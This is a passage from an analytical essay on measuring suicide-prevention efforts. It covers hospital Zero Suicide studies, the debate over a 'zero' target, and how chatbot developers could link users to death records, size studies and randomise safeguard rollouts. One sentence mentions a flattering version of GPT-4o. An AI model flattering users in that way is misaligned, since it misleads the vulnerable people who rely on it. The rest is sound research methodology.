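The remaining two systems had already started the programme when the study began, so the study has no earlier period to compare them with. The rate in Kaiser Permanente's Washington region fell from 71.8 to 42.7 per 100,000. Henry Ford had the lowest rate throughout, starting at 11.3. The study's text says this rate fell to 0.3, but the trend in its model implies about 8. The sixfold difference between the two systems in the same year is probably partly due to how each one recorded attempts.

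A comparison group would have helped with several of these problems. Ahmedani and colleagues considered a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change in places that start a programme with the change in places that don't. It assumes that rates in both groups would have moved in parallel without the programme. The data violated that assumption, so they dropped the design.

Without a comparison group, anything else that changed in a system at about the same time could look like an effect of Zero Suicide. A system might have hired more therapists, for example. The Joint Commission also tightened its requirements on suicide screening in July 2019, three months after system B started. But the four systems started at different times over two and a half years, so a single national event could not easily explain the improvement in three of them.

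A randomised trial would provide even stronger evidence. Stapelberg and colleagues call for one but expect ethical objections to withholding the programme from patients at risk. Clinics could instead start the programme in a random order, so that all of them eventually offered it and those still waiting served as the comparison. The US government is also evaluating health systems that receive its Zero Suicide grants. The agency responsible, SAMHSA (2024), requested clearance to collect data on staff training, patients' experiences, suicide attempts and deaths.

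### How much of the programme patients received

A weak result may mean that a programme doesn't work or that patients didn't receive it, so Ahmedani and colleagues report how often staff carried out each step in 2019. Staff screened for suicide risk at 73 per cent of 4.7 million mental health visits. Of the 128,996 people who screened positive, 77 per cent had a full risk assessment. Of the 19,528 whose assessment confirmed a risk, 82 per cent received a safety plan or advice on making their surroundings safer.

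Each percentage covers only the people who completed the previous step. If people at risk were as likely as anyone else to miss each step, only about 46 per cent of those who needed a plan would have received one (0.73 × 0.77 × 0.82). The true share could be higher, because staff who failed to screen someone at one visit may have done so at the next. Even so, the programme the study tested probably missed a large share of the people it was for.

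Delivery was worse at a regional mental health service in Victoria, Australia, where Porter and colleagues audited 334 patient records. Its ordinary teams completed 97 of the 154 assessments (63 per cent) required by their own screening results. In August 2019, six months after the staff training, they completed 16 of 35. A specialist team that had used the approach for longer completed nearly all of its assessments, so the steps are feasible for staff with the time and experience.

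Delivery can also improve quickly. Hogan and Goldstein Grumet report that at a network of community clinics in New York, the share of patients who screened positive and received a safety plan rose from 38 to 84 per cent in two years, after managers built a template into the electronic records and monitored its use.

### The argument over "zero"

Some critics accept most of the programme's practices but object to its goal. Sjöstrand and Eyal (2023), in *The phantasm of zero suicide*, compare it to a health authority announcing a goal of zero heart attacks. They argue that failure is certain because nobody knows how to achieve either goal, and they expect frustration, distrust and "finger-pointing" to follow. They also fear that treating every suicide as preventable will deepen the guilt of staff and bereaved relatives.

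They also warn that the goal could distort care. Clinicians cannot predict which patients will die by suicide, so a hospital aiming for zero would have to intervene with many people who would not have died that way. Some interventions, such as a follow-up call, do little harm, but admitting people to hospital against their will can do a lot. A service that measures its performance by suicides may also give less attention to patients who are severely ill but not suicidal.

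Sjöstrand and Eyal cite Sweden, which adopted a national goal of zero suicides in 2008. Its suicide rate has hardly changed since, while rates in comparable European countries have fallen. This is weak evidence against the American programme because Sweden's goal covered the whole population and had no measurable targets, whereas Henry Ford's covered a known group of patients and gave staff specific duties.

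Defenders reply that "zero" is an aspiration, and that a hospital aiming to reduce suicides by only 10 per cent has accepted the other 90 per cent in advance and will not look hard for ways to prevent them. Hogan and Goldstein Grumet describe the programme as both an aspirational goal and a set of practices, and say that leaders must support staff who lose a patient. Henry Ford also made just culture one of the programme's three main components, so that clinicians could report a suspected suicide without fear of punishment.

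Sjöstrand and Eyal answer that a goal is too vague to guide anyone if nobody means it literally. They accept that an unrealistic goal can be justified if there is a clear way for it to lead to major improvements, but they see no such way for Zero Suicide. The programme's seven parts seem to offer at least the beginning of one.

The critics are probably right that the word "zero" can do harm, particularly where managers adopt the target without the protection for staff. But none of the studies compares a service that aims for zero suicides with one that uses the same practices under a more modest goal. The evidence therefore supports the programme as a whole and doesn't show whether the target itself contributes. A health system could adopt the screening, safety plans and follow-up calls without the slogan.

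### Counting everyone

Henry Ford continued to review individual deaths. *Collecting Mortality Data to Drive Real-Time Improvement in Suicide Prevention* describes how staff carried out a root cause analysis of each suicide they learned about, examining the patient's treatment, contact with the service and any errors in the system. They then checked whether a procedure needed to change and re-examined the treatment of patients with similar symptoms.

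Henry Ford's team could go further than an ordinary review and see what happened to the suicide rate, because it had a defined population. The figures covered members of one health insurance plan who had used the mental health service that year, so the team could list them all, including people who had stopped coming.

The team could also find most of the deaths. Families and clinicians reported some, and the insurer passed on the names of members whose cover had ended because they had died. State death records arrived about two years later and provided a check. The team's reports and the state records each included 27 of the 31 known suicides, and 23 appeared in both. If the two sources missed deaths independently, the expected number missing from both is less than one. The real number may be a little higher, because neither source would include a patient who had lost touch with the service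 and whose death the state recorded as an accident.

The team could keep adjusting the programme and checking the results with a list of patients and a count of deaths. They didn't have to establish why a particular patient died, which matters because a person's reasons "can never be entirely knowable", according to *Suicide Investigations in Adult Community Mental Health Services*.

Hogan and Goldstein Grumet are more cautious about using deaths to guide improvement. Because official records arrive so late, they see the suicide rate mainly as the ultimate measure of safety and would base everyday decisions on screening rates and follow-up contacts. Henry Ford's faster internal count avoids this delay, but the numbers are still small. With about two deaths a year, the team could judge the programme as a whole over several years, but it could not tell which of its changes had helped.

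## Tracking outcomes among users

Henry Ford Health could judge its suicide prevention programme because it had a list of patients and could find out which of them had died. A chatbot company has a far longer list of users but rarely learns when one of them dies. Most of its published safety figures describe its model's replies, because it knows much more about those.

### What developers publish now

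The most complete figures come from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI's post about its October update to ChatGPT's default model. With help from more than 170 clinicians, OpenAI described how the model should respond to someone in distress, then measured how often it did. Its results for suicide and self-harm follow.

| What OpenAI examined | Result for the updated model |
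|---|---|
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations, graded by software | 91% of replies met the standard, up from 77% for the August version |
| A sample of 630, rated by clinicians | 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |
| Live conversations | About 65% fewer replies fell short than before |
| Difficult long conversations | More than 95% "reliability" |

In the software-graded test, the share of failing replies fell from 23 to 9 per cent. That is a cut of about 61 per cent, close to the 65 per cent OpenAI estimates for live conversations. But OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so 9 per cent is not the failure rate for ordinary users. OpenAI does not give the starting rate for live conversations. A 65 per cent fall could be from 10 to 3.5 per cent or from 1 to 0.35 per cent, and ten times as many people would receive a bad reply in the first case.

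The standard for judging replies is also uncertain, since clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI warns that its later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones because it keeps revising its methods.

Even without these problems, the figures would still be process measures, because they count how often the model replied as OpenAI wanted. Reducing bad replies probably helps users, but nobody knows how many deaths or injuries it prevents.

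In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers. Teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average can be low even if a small group talks to the chatbot all night, and some of the lawsuits concern such heavy use. If ChatGPT had 50 million teenage users, 2 per cent would be a million people.

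OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user paused or left within five minutes. This is more informative than a count of reminders because it records what people did. But many conversations end within any given five minutes. If 40 per cent would have ended anyway, the reminder made a difference in fewer than one conversation in ten. OpenAI could measure the reminder's effect by withholding it from a random half of eligible conversations for a week, but it would still not know whether the teenagers who left were better off.

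Outside testers mostly measure replies too. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT for Teens missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute's test conversations called for. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that the institute's parent organisation, Common Sense Media, receives funding from OpenAI, which disputes the findings. The result does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's 91 per cent, because the two tests used different models, prompts and standards.

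Other developers publish less that is useful for comparison. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* covers how Claude performs in tests on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. Anthropic also has internal procedures for concerns raised by users or third parties, under which staff assess how specific and imminent a suicide risk is. Those cases could provide some information on outcomes if staff recorded what happened to each person afterwards. Google's *An update on our mental health work* describes a redesigned help panel in Gemini and a one-touch link to crisis hotlines. Meta and Character.AI do not seem to have published comparable rates.

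A common test would at least make the process measures comparable. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, points out that the industry has not agreed on how to reply appropriately to a suicidal user, or even on how to identify one. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has tested several developers' chatbots on suicide risk and found improvement. It plans to release its tools publicly by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Study* (2026).

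### What a count of outcomes needs

A company that tracks outcomes among users first has to decide which users to count. If it counts those its classifier flags for suicide risk, the group changes whenever the company changes the classifier. Suppose the old classifier flags a million people, of whom 500 die by suicide within a year, a rate of 50 per 100,000. A more sensitive version flags those people and a million others at lower risk, and 100 of the added users die by suicide in the same period. The flagged group now has 600 deaths among two million people, so its rate has fallen by 40 per cent, to 30 per 100,000, even though no deaths were prevented.

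The company can avoid this by running one fixed version of the classifier on everyone's conversations for measurement, even if the live product uses a different version. It also has to keep people in the group after they stop using the chatbot, because otherwise a safeguard that drove suicidal users away would appear to have protected them.

Tracking outcomes also requires knowing who the users are. An email address is not enough to search most death records, because a search usually requires a name and date of birth or an official number. Some people use ChatGPT without logging in, and others lie about their age. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as adults and told ChatGPT that the user was 13. The chatbot acknowledged this, but after many days the accounts still hadn't switched to the teen version.

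Most rich countries keep death records, but these are incomplete and slow to become available. In the United States, researchers can search a given year's deaths in the National Death Index, a federal database, about a year after that year ends. Denmark and Sweden give every resident a number that links medical and death records, which makes matching far easier. Hospital records would add suicide attempts and other severe injuries, but the United States has no single national source for these records.

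The company also needs to count deaths and hospital admissions within a fixed time window, such as the 90 days after a user's first conversation about suicide in the study period. The window has to start in the same way for people with and without the new safeguard. If it started at the first worrying message for one group and when an alert went out for the other, everyone in the second group would by definition have survived until the alert.

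An outside body, such as a university or public health agency, should do the matching, and could publish the result even if it embarrassed the company. If the company did the matching and found a rise in deaths, it would have produced evidence for the people suing it, so it might prefer to stop looking.

### Why medical records don't solve it

Researchers studying Zero Suicide across six health systems had nearly all of these things. The systems served more than nine million patients a year, and the team had linked medical records to death records, which most health systems do not do consistently. Even so, *Challenges of Population-based Measurement of Suicide Prevention Activities Across Multiple Health Systems* (Yarborough, Ahmedani et al., 2019) describes how much trouble they had working out what care patients had received.

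Screening was the easiest part to track, because most of the systems already used a standard depression questionnaire with one question about suicidal thoughts and stored the answers in a searchable field. A more detailed suicide scale was harder, because some clinicians entered a score and others summarised the answers in their notes. Follow-up care was harder still. If a patient at risk should have a visit within two weeks, it is unclear whether a phone call, a secure message, or an appointment with a different doctor about something else counts. Yarborough and colleagues found too little evidence to settle such questions.

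Safety plans were the hardest to track, because patients often wrote them on paper. Researchers sometimes had to read the notes one by one to find out whether a plan existed. In response, the health systems agreed on a common set of data fields, which each system could display to its clinicians in its own way.

A chatbot company can track its safeguards much more easily, because its logs record whether a crisis message appeared and, to the second, when. The common fields are still worth copying, because if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each defined "crisis message shown" differently, nobody could pool their results, even with perfect death records.

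Official records probably also undercount suicides because, as Yarborough and colleagues note, American coroners and medical examiners need strong proof that a death was intentional. This matters less when a study compares two groups of users. If the records miss a fifth of suicides in both groups, the ratio of their suicide rates stays the same, although the study needs a quarter more people to be equally precise.

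### Four sources of information

A company could learn about outcomes in several ways.

| Source | Cost | Main bias | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching consenting users to death records | Moderate, with a wait of a year or more | People who agree may differ from those who refuse | Names leave the company, with permission |
| Surveys with follow-up | High for each person | The dead can't answer, and people in crisis may not | Respondents choose what to reveal |
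| Coroner and death-review data | Low for the company, high for investigators | Depends on who checks the person's devices | The dead cannot consent, but officials already hold the files |
| Signal detection from reports | Low | Publicity brings in more reports | Needs little beyond the report |

Matching users to death records can be inexpensive. The National Death Index has in the past charged researchers roughly 20 cents a person for each year searched, including the cause of death. The main difficulty is consent, because the people who agree to take part may be few and unrepresentative. UK Biobank, a British health study, recruited only about 5 per cent of the people it invited, and its volunteers have died at much lower rates than the general population. A study of volunteers can still fairly compare people with and without a safeguard, but the result may not hold for people who would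 never volunteer.

Surveys can ask users about suicide attempts, distress and whether they called the number the chatbot recommended. Reviews of the research have found that asking people about suicide doesn't make them more suicidal, which addresses the most common worry about such surveys. A company would still need clinicians ready to respond to some of the answers. It would also have to follow up with people who didn't reply, since some may have just lost interest in surveys but others may be in hospital.

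Coroners and death-review teams can collect information about people who never agreed to take part in a study. In Britain, a team led by Cathryn Rodway used inquests and other official reports to study 544 people under 20 who had died by suicide, and found a suicide-related online experience in about a quarter of cases. Officials could record chatbot use in the same way, but the share who had used a chatbot would mean little by itself because use is so common. In a survey by the Youth AI Safety Institute, two-thirds of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot, so finding the same share among young people who died would not be a sign of danger.

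Drug regulators use *signal detection* to spot unexpected harms in reports from doctors and patients. They compare the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular harm with the share for all other drugs. Suppose 60 of 1,000 harm reports about one chatbot mention suicide, compared with 200 of 10,000 reports about all other chatbots. The shares are 6 and 2 per cent, a ratio of 3. Regulators often take a closer look when the ratio reaches 2. A company could compare versions of its own model in the same way, and notice within weeks if complaints changed after an update.

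The method can work with very few cases. In 1999, 15 reports of bowel obstruction led American health officials to suspend a new rotavirus vaccine, and later studies confirmed the risk. The method can also mislead, particularly about suicide. In 2009, the US drug regulator put its strongest warning on varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, after reports of suicidal behaviour. A later trial of about 8,000 people found no significant increase in serious psychiatric effects, and the regulator removed the warning in 2016. Smokers already had a higher risk of suicide, as people who turn to a chatbot in distress surely do.

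Signal detection therefore seems best used as a continuous warning system, with matched death records as the main test of whether a safeguard works. Surveys would record the injuries that death records leave out. The coroners' data would help most with people who used a chatbot anonymously.

### How many people it would take

Deaths are rare even among people at high risk, so a study of them has to be very large. Suppose a company wants to know whether a safeguard reduces suicides by 20 per cent. It compares two equal groups, accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The standard formula gives the number of deaths it needs across both groups:

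deaths = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 0.8)² = 4 × 7.85 ÷ 0.0498 ≈ 630

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm limit, the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of success, and the 4 from having two groups of equal size. The ln 0.8 is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two death rates. The number of users does not appear in the formula because the precision of the comparison depends almost entirely on the number of deaths.

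To convert the number of deaths it needs into a number of users, the company has to assume a death rate. If the rate is 50 per 100,000 people a year without the safeguard and 40 with it, the average is 45, and the company would need 1.4 million *person-years* to observe 630 deaths. One person followed for a year contributes one person-year. The group without the safeguard would have about 350 deaths and the group with it about 280.

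| True fall in suicides | Deaths needed | Person-years at an average of 45 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65 | 145,000 |
| 30% | 247 | 550,000 |
| 20% | 630 | 1.4 million |
| 10% | 2,830 | 6.3 million |

The rate of 45 is an assumption, and the required study size depends on it. Americans aged 15 to 19 die by suicide at a rate of around 10 per 100,000 a year. At that rate, a study would need 6.3 million person-years to detect a 20 per cent fall.

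Most single features would have a much smaller effect than 20 per cent. In the invented example of Trusted Contact, the feature reached about 2.5 per cent of users in crisis. If it halved the risk for all of them, suicides in the whole group would fall by 1.25 per cent, and a study would need to include about 200,000 deaths to detect that change. No company will run a study that large. It makes more sense to test several safeguards together, or to enrol more people in the feature before testing it.

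In theory, OpenAI could easily reach 1.4 million person-years of follow-up. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so if the share who show explicit signs of suicidal planning is still 0.15 per cent, about 1.5 million people do so each week, and following one week's group for a year would be enough.

The need for consent and searchable death records limits how many users a study can follow. Suppose ten million different people have such conversations in a year, a fifth of them live where researchers can search death records, and a tenth of those agree to take part. That leaves 200,000 people. If OpenAI enrolled that many each year and kept following all of them, it would pass 1.4 million person-years early in the fourth year, then wait another year for the records. By then it would have replaced its model several times, so the study could test a lasting policy, such as alerting a trusted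 person, but not a particular model.

A small company can't do it alone. With 20,000 users at risk and the same death rate, it would expect nine suicides a year and need 70 years of data. If nine deaths became six the next year, that wouldn't show that anything had improved. The company could pool its user data with other companies' if they all agreed on the definitions.

The study could also count suicide attempts. The World Health Organization has estimated that there are more than 20 attempts for each suicide death. At 20 times the rate, the study would need about 70,000 person-years, which the small company could collect in three and a half years if everyone took part. But attempts and deaths don't always rise and fall together, so a fall in one is only moderate evidence of a fall in the other.

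### A gradual release as the comparison

Companies rarely give a new feature to everyone on the same day. In a *staggered rollout*, some users receive it first and others later. If the company chooses the order at random, the users still waiting form a fair comparison group, and everyone gets the feature in the end.

Yarborough and colleagues had hoped to make a similar comparison among the six health systems. The systems were starting different parts of Zero Suicide at different times, so those that had not yet started could serve as controls. But nobody had assigned the order at random, and the systems' trends differed too much for the comparison to work. A company that randomises hundreds of thousands of accounts wouldn't have this problem, because the two groups would be alike on average.

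The company should randomise individual accounts rather than countries, because countries are too few and differ too much. It should also compare people over the same weeks, because suicide rates vary with the season. Some people will have two accounts or use another company's chatbot, which makes the groups' experiences more alike and a real effect look smaller.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens to accounts gradually, so it could have compared teenagers who already had the new version with those still waiting. The Youth AI Safety Institute called the launch "a natural experiment", though its prompts tested only the product. Even the data needed for a simpler analysis are not public. On the day of the launch, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took to arrive, and how often the system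 failed to send one.

A rollout can provide evidence about deaths only if the delay is long enough. If half the users wait three months, each person contributes a quarter of a year to the comparison, so reaching 1.4 million person-years requires 5.6 million people. A two-week wait would require about 36 million. A fast rollout can still show whether a safeguard changes what people do in the app or what they report in a survey a week later.

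### Consent, trust and withheld safeguards

The most serious objection to tracking outcomes is that it means monitoring people in crisis. OpenAI already scans conversations for signs of suicide risk, so matching users to their medical outcomes would not require anyone to read more conversations. But it would require names and birth dates that many users have never given, and it would create a file that identifies people in distress and records those outcomes. If the file leaked, they could lose jobs or relationships.

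Better design can remove much of this danger. The company could invite all adult users to take part at an ordinary moment, not just after a disclosure, so that nobody has to decide in a crisis and taking part reveals nothing about a person's state of mind. It would send the matching body each participant's name, birth date and a random code. The matching body would search the death records, remove the names and put the codes and causes of death on a secure research computer. The company would separately send that computer the codes, along with which safeguards each person had and whether the frozen classifier had flagged them. Researchers would join the two files there, and the company would receive only totals, excluding any small enough to identify someone.

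With this protection, the company would never learn which users had died, so to investigate incidents it would have to keep finding individual cases through families, police and its own reports. The protection seems worth this limitation, because the company should not treat a user's agreement to contribute to a statistic as permission to reopen their conversations.

Even a careful scheme might frighten people. Users who learn that a chatbot company checks death records may stop confiding in the chatbot, and some have nobody else to confide in. Before starting, the company can estimate at little expense how many would stop. It could send the invitation to a random 1 per cent of users and check whether they later close their accounts more often, or talk about suicidal thoughts less often, than users who weren't invited. If the difference is large, the company should drop the scheme or redesign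 it.

Randomising a safeguard raises the harder question of whether it is acceptable to make some users wait for it. In the study of 1.4 million person-years, if the safeguard works as well as the company hopes, the group that waits would have 350 deaths instead of 280. Shortening the wait wouldn't avoid the 70 extra deaths, because the study would then need more people. Many people were outraged in 2014 when it emerged that Facebook had altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to study their emotions without asking them, even though nobody had suggested that the experiment caused any deaths.

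Defenders of randomisation can reply that the company doesn't know the safeguard works. Alerts to parents might save some teenagers and endanger others, and if they do more harm than good, releasing them to everyone at once is more dangerous than testing them on some users first. Companies already test other changes this way, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. More recently, OpenAI tested safety summaries, which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that builds up over time, and reported that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. If companies may run experiments to learn what users like, it would be odd to forbid them from testing whether a safeguard prevents deaths.

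That reply works only where there is real doubt. If replays show that a new version has stopped giving dangerous instructions, the company should release it to everybody immediately and end the comparison. For doubtful cases, medical trials use an independent committee that can stop a study early if one group is doing much worse. A committee overseeing a chatbot study would need survey answers or hospital data every few weeks, because official death records arrive too late.

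The objection is weakest when a company can't serve everyone at once. Trusted Contact depends on a small team of human reviewers, and a company with too few of them has to make some users wait. In 2008 Oregon had fewer places in its public health insurance programme than applicants, so it drew names by lot, and researchers compared the winners with the losers for years afterwards. A chatbot company short of reviewers could also choose by lot who gets the feature first.
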